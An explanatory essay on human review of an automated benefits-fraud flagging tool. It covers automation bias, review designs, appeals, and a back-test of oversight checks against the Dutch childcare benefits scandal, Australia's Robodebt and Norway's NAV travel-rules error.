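The benefits office can start with its own log. In an earlier example, the tool flagged 900 applications a year, of which 400 contained an error and 500 did not. Suppose officials accept a tenth of the wrong flags and dismiss a fifth of the right ones. Then 50 applicants with correct applications have their payments delayed, and 80 errors get through. The officials override 450 + 80 = 530 flags, or 59 per cent. Most of these overrides are correct, though a manager might take the high rate as a sign that officials are rejecting the tool.

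If officials instead override only 45 flags (5 per cent), they accept at least 455 wrong ones. A low override rate is reassuring only if the tool is usually right.

Automation bias can also distort the check on aggregated outcomes. The office counts a flag as wrong when an official finds no error, so officials who accept nearly every flag make the tool look accurate. With 45 overrides, the recorded false positive share is at most 0.45 per cent of applicants, when the true figure is 5 per cent. The recorded gap between groups would shrink too, and the tool might pass its equality check because nobody was reviewing its flags properly. To detect this, the office needs someone else to re-examine a random sample of flags without seeing the tool's score or the first official's verdict.

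### Designing a better review

In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that agencies should treat fraud examiners' over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable design problem instead of a personal failing. Several design changes could plausibly help, though the evidence for them comes mostly from outside government.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** forces reviewers to think for themselves. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a benefits office should expect complaints from its staff.

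In our office, the caseworker could examine the payslips and record a view before the software shows why it flagged the application. Caseworkers would still know that the application had been flagged, unless the office mixed in some unflagged ones. Reviewing 100 unflagged applications at 45 minutes each would add 75 hours of work, but would also help the office estimate how many errors the tool misses.

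Practising on files that include the tool's mistakes may help new caseworkers, because early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They could start with 20 old files in which the tool was wrong about half the time. The office would have to tell them that real flags are wrong at a different rate, or they might learn to distrust the tool too much.

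**Planted test files** show whether the review still works months later. If the office plants 40 wrong flags in the queue over a year and officials catch 30, it knows they miss roughly a quarter. The test takes only 30 hours of staff time. Staff should know that such files exist, and the office should use the results to improve the process before it considers blaming anyone.

Reviewers can add to the tool's assessment when they have **information that the tool lacks**. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 on meaningful human intervention in automated decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* says that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, beyond the algorithm's inputs. A caseworker who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation.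 By phoning the applicant, the caseworker may learn that a payslip is missing because the employer went bankrupt.

None of these designs will help if reviewers have too little time for each flag.

### How an affected person appeals

Applicants can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal. A flag may delay a payment for weeks without any formal refusal, and in some legal systems the applicant may have to wait for the refusal before appealing. Canada's guide defines administrative decisions more broadly, to include launching an investigation into someone's conduct, and the directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge such decisions.

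The American rules require a review and appeal process that doesn't burden people unnecessarily, and let agencies adapt an existing one. But Vought's memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, so if an agency ignores the requirement, an applicant has to rely on other laws. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Homo Digitalis (2025), a digital rights group, has studied this right along with other remedies.

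The benefits office could let people challenge the flag itself. In its letter, the office would give the information that led to the flag, such as earnings of 900 euros on the form but 1,150 euros in the tax data, and explain how to correct it by phone, by post or in person. An official who had not worked on the case would decide within five working days. If the applicant was at risk of eviction, the office would pay in the meantime and recover the money later if the flag proved right.

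A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. Suppose an applicant shows that the tax data were a year out of date. The office can search its log for every other flag that relied on the same data, correct those files and pay the people it kept waiting.

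## Testing the check against three benefits scandals

A back-test runs a check on old records to see whether it would have raised an alarm in time. Investors back-test trading rules on past prices. A benefits agency could use cases where a government later admitted it had wronged people. Three such cases are well documented: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt, and the travel rules that Norway's welfare agency misapplied.

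A fair back-test uses only the law, advice and data that the agency had at the time. It is easy now to write a rule that Robodebt breaks, but in 2015 the department's own lawyers and managers would have written the rule. The official inquiries describe the agencies' files without reproducing them, so the verdicts below are judgements about what a check would probably have found.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

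Dutch parents have been able to claim a childcare allowance since 2005. The tax administration pays it in advance, and parents must pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If parents could not prove they had paid their whole share, or if a signature was missing, officials reclaimed the allowance for the entire year.

Suppose a family's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The allowance covers 75 per cent, or 9,000 euros, and the parents owe the other 3,000 but can prove they paid only 2,400. Under a proportionate rule, the allowance would cover 75 per cent of the 11,400 euros that the childcare centre can be shown to have received, or 8,550 euros, so the family would repay 450. Under the Dutch practice, the family had to repay all 9,000, twenty times as much, although it had already spent the money on childcare. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a payment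 plan based on what the family could afford. The family then owed 375 euros a month for two years and could lose its car or home.

Between 2013 and 2019, according to de Graaf, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. By one estimate, 1,675 children were taken from their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, states that no law explicitly required full repayment. In 2009, the tax administration asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the allowance to zero when parents had not paid their share. The State Advocate recommended judging each case on its merits, thought partial payment was possible, and called the strict option of paying nothing "arguable". The administration chose the strict option, and the Council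 of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019.

A check based on the State Advocate's advice might have rejected these repayment demands at first. But once the court had ruled, a careful lawyer would have rewritten the rule, and the check would have approved every demand for 9,000 euros. De Graaf describes a team leader who sought legal advice in 2014 because he could do nothing for families in painful situations. The lawyers told him that everything complied with the law, and the check would have produced the same result.

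A rules check could have caught a different abuse. When officials suspected fraud at a childcare organisation, they sometimes stopped the allowances of all its clients without investigating each family. This was unlawful. Software can easily check that every stopped payment has an individual decision on file.

Outcome indicators would have been more likely to expose the problem in the repayments case. The tax administration used a self-learning model to select applications for extra checks, and one of the model's several dozen inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the data protection authority found that using this input had been discriminatory at least from March 2016 to October 2018. Comparing how often the model selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would probably have revealed a gap. The false discovery rate might still have looked fine, because officials treated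 a missing signature as an error, so flagging an honest parent with untidy paperwork could count as correct.

The ratio of the amount reclaimed to the amount the parents could not account for would have been more informative. In the example it is 9,000 ÷ 600 = 15, and calculating it requires no data on nationality. But the administration tracked other numbers. From 2013 it had 25 million euros for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A full repayment would have looked like progress towards that target.

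A check on explanations would have found the most problems. From 2012 to 2019, officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people malicious or grossly negligent. When the government later examined a random sample, it found 94 per cent of the sampled labels unjustified by present-day criteria. Officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. Software can detect an empty reason field, and a model judge could have looked for the evidence.

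### Robodebt in Australia

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt departed from this rule. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked for evidence that the report was right. Anyone who could not provide it had to repay part of the benefit, in some cases for periods as far back as 2010.

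Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight. Two people each earn $26,000 in a year, claim the benefit for 13 fortnights and report no earnings for those fortnights. One is a student who earned everything in the other half of the year, and the other is a shop worker who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it.

| | Student | Shop worker |
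|---|---|---|
| Yearly income in the tax records | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Actual earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| True overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |
| Debt according to averaging | $5,525 | $5,525 |

The debt is (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = 425 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The yearly figure is the same for both people, so no calculation based on it alone can tell them apart. Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

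The first debts of the 2015 pilot would have failed a simple rule that the income used for a fortnight must come from a record of that fortnight. This doesn't depend on hindsight, because LSJ reports that in November 2014 lawyers had advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

But the result depends on who wrote the rule. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. In 2017, the Department of Social Services obtained further legal advice, which the Royal Commission considered incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer. A programmer who relied on that advice might have coded averaging as permitted.

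The agency's older calculations had problems too. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a tribunal ordered the agency in 2021 to recalculate two debts because of how it had apportioned income under a provision in force from 2003 to 2020. A rule copied from the agency's long-standing practice would have missed this problem.

Outcome indicators could easily have missed Robodebt. If someone didn't respond, the department treated the debt as real, so each unanswered letter would have made income averaging look accurate. Finding the true error rate would have required payslips for a random sample of debts. A check on explanations would have caught the problem only if it tested whether the reason given proved the debt, not just whether the letter gave one. A letter could have told the student that tax records showed more income than she had reported, but this would not have proved that she earned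 anything in the fortnights concerned.

The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It later admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at at least 1.763 billion dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about 751 million dollars of that.

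### Travel rules in Norway

Norway's welfare agency, NAV, pays benefits to people who are ill, care for a sick relative or are trying to return to work after an illness. The National Insurance Act requires recipients to stay in Norway, and NAV assumed they could spend at most four weeks a year abroad, and only with its permission. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which applies much of EU law to three countries outside the Union. Since June 2012, an EU regulation that overrides the Act has let people keep these benefits while staying in another EEA country. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years*, NAV thought the regulation covered only people who lived abroad, not those on a temporary stay.

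*Blindsonen* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020), the report of the official inquiry, gives NAV's estimate that the mistake affected more than 4,000 people. About 1,100 received wrongful demands for repayment, averaging 92,000 kroner in the cases NAV had finished reviewing. About 75 people may have been wrongly convicted, and some went to prison. NAV could enforce the mistake more easily because it could trace a recipient's internet address to another country.

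A rules check would have made things worse. The circulars, which were caseworkers' internal instructions for applying the law, misstated the regulation. A programmer would almost certainly have based the check on them. It would have passed wrongful refusals and failed correct decisions to let a patient keep a benefit while staying with family in Sweden.

A solver could have found the conflict if someone had coded the Act and the regulation separately and asked whether both could hold for that patient. This would have required a lawyer who knew that the regulation applied and understood what it meant by "stay". The inquiry found that the ministry, prosecutors, courts, defence lawyers and academics had nearly all overlooked the issue. Even the Supreme Court had upheld a prison sentence without considering the regulation.

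Checking explanations would not have helped either. A letter saying that someone had lost a benefit for leaving Norway without permission gave NAV's real reason, but that reason was legally wrong.

An indicator that grouped successful challenges by their legal grounds had the best chance of detecting the error. The National Insurance Court, the tribunal that hears appeals, first identified the error in June 2017 and overturned more decisions over the following year. Before that, NAV had reversed some individual decisions when people challenged its interpretation, but had left the circulars unchanged. If there were enough of these reversals, the indicator might have raised an alarm sooner.

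### Comparing the results

| Scandal | Check against rules | Outcome indicators | Check on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Passes full repayments until October 2019; fails the stopping of payments to whole groups | Probably fails, on nationality or on the size of repayments | Fails, because many labels of malice lack a recorded reason or evidence |
| Robodebt | Fails from 2015 if the rule follows the Act; may pass if it follows the department's practice | May pass unless somebody checks a random sample against payslips | Fails only if it asks for proof of earnings in the fortnight |
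| Norwegian travel rules | Passes wrongful refusals and fails correct decisions | Fails from mid-2017 if it counts lost appeals by legal grounds | Passes, because the letters give the agency's real reason |

No single type of check works in all three cases. Outcome indicators come closest, but each case needs a different one, and the right one is much easier to choose after reading the inquiry.

Testing the indicators on three scandals also can't show how often they raise false alarms. Suppose an agency tests its indicators on 100 past programmes, of which three were scandals. If the indicators raise an alarm for all three but also for 20 of the others, only 3 of the 23 alarms (13 per cent) are correct. The agency should therefore include ordinary programmes in its back-test. It should also ask someone who doesn't know how each programme ended to choose the indicators.

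### Whether a bias towards savings explains all three

De Graaf argues that all three scandals resulted from governments using bias as a coping strategy, putting efficiency and fighting fraud above fairness and lawfulness. If that is right, checks that give the neglected values equal attention should help.

The argument fits Robodebt well. The Royal Commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The department expected to save about a billion dollars. It could have followed the Act as it stood, so bad law was not the main problem.

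In the Netherlands, the bias is plausible but older than de Graaf suggests. He links full repayment and the missing hardship clause to a strict law that took effect in January 2014, after the media had exposed a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud. The parliamentary inquiry found that both began much earlier. The Council of State recommended a hardship clause in 2004, but the cabinet rejected it because the tax administration had to process huge numbers of payments mechanically. The administration chose full repayment in 2009. Outrage over the gang later made an existing practice harsher.

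Norway fits least well. Norges offentlige utredninger names the failure to align the Act with European law as a major cause, along with a lack of expertise and critical thinking. An agency with no interest in saving money could have misread the regulation in the same way. The report also says that successive governments paid more attention to efficiency, fraud and benefits going abroad than to individual rights, but the concern with fraud explains why NAV reported so many people to the police better than it explains the misreading.

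Judicial deference to the agency also explains part of the Dutch and Norwegian cases, since years of favourable rulings gave officials little reason to doubt themselves. It doesn't explain Robodebt, however. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, a method the department continued to use.

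Another problem is that all three cases are scandals. Many agencies have to save money and catch fraud, and most probably do so without ruining thousands of lives. To show that this pressure caused the scandals, researchers would need to compare these three agencies with others under similar pressure that avoided disaster.

### Whether an alarm would have changed anything

Officials in all three countries had warnings from people long before they changed course.

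| Country | Warning | Change of practice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | August 2013: officials call full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who did not know the rules | October 2019: ministers decide to end it | 6 years |
| Australia | November 2014: lawyers advise that averaging does not accord with legislation | November 2019: the government stops relying on it alone | 5 years |
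| Norway | June 2017: the tribunal finds that NAV has misread the regulation | June 2019: NAV tells its staff to change practice | 2 years |

Officials could easily have ignored an alarm from software too, as they had other warnings. It might have helped most in the Netherlands, where ministers said they had heard about individual cases without realising how many there were. A monthly count of families who owed more than ten times the amount they could not account for would have been harder to dismiss as isolated cases. NAV had also treated earlier questions about its interpretation as individual cases.

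Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years. Managers who withheld information from the Ombudsman could also have withheld an alarm, so the software would have had to send it to the Ombudsman directly, along with the rule that failed and the legal advice behind it.

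The Norwegian case shows that people can be harmed when a warning doesn't pause enforcement. NAV's appeals unit told its directorate about the disagreement with the tribunal in autumn 2017. Between August 2017 and the change of practice in 2019, NAV reported another 33 people to the police. NAV could have spared them by suspending such reports until the legal question was settled.

### Reforms and hardship clauses

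Australia cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The anti-corruption commission says that the government has since carried out those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and that these changes should prevent a repetition. That is still a prediction, since the safeguards matter most when officials have a reason to evade them.

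Compensation took much longer. New evidence from the Royal Commission reopened the class action, and a court approved a further settlement in June 2026. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people will share 475 million dollars, an average of 3,800 dollars each. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars, well over twice the expected saving.

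By June 2020, NAV had paid back about 34 million kroner and cancelled 55 million in debts. *Trygd over landegrensene* (Norges offentlige utredninger, 2021), the report of a committee set up that month, reviewed how Norwegian social security law fits with international agreements. Norway's Supreme Court has since confirmed that the old practice broke European law. The 2020 inquiry also recommended that when a court or tribunal disagrees with NAV's reading of the law, NAV must either challenge the ruling or change its practice for everyone. NAV could easily code this requirement so that each such ruling opens a task that staff can close only by appealing further or by correcting the rule and every similar case.

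The Netherlands replaced full repayment with proportionate repayment in December 2019, and added a hardship clause to its benefits law the following year. Proportionate repayment is a calculation, so software can apply it to every family, and the family in the example would owe 450 euros without having to ask for leniency. This answers much of the cabinet's 2004 objection that exceptions would disrupt a system built for mass payments. A hardship clause is for unforeseen situations, and it helps only if an official recognises the hardship and feels free to act on it. Officials who had labelled thousands of parents malicious on little or no evidence would probably have rarely used such a clause.

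Neither reform has resolved the problem. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they regard people's constitutional rights (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

Our benefits office could at least monitor whether its own hardship clause works. Suppose it sends 300 large repayment demands a year and applies the clause to two of them. Two may not be too few, because the other 298 people may be able to pay. To find out, someone could read 30 of those 298 files and phone the people. If six of the 30 had fallen behind on their rent because of the demand, the office would have good reason to think that about 60 of the 298 were in the same position, and that its officials were not using the clause when they should.
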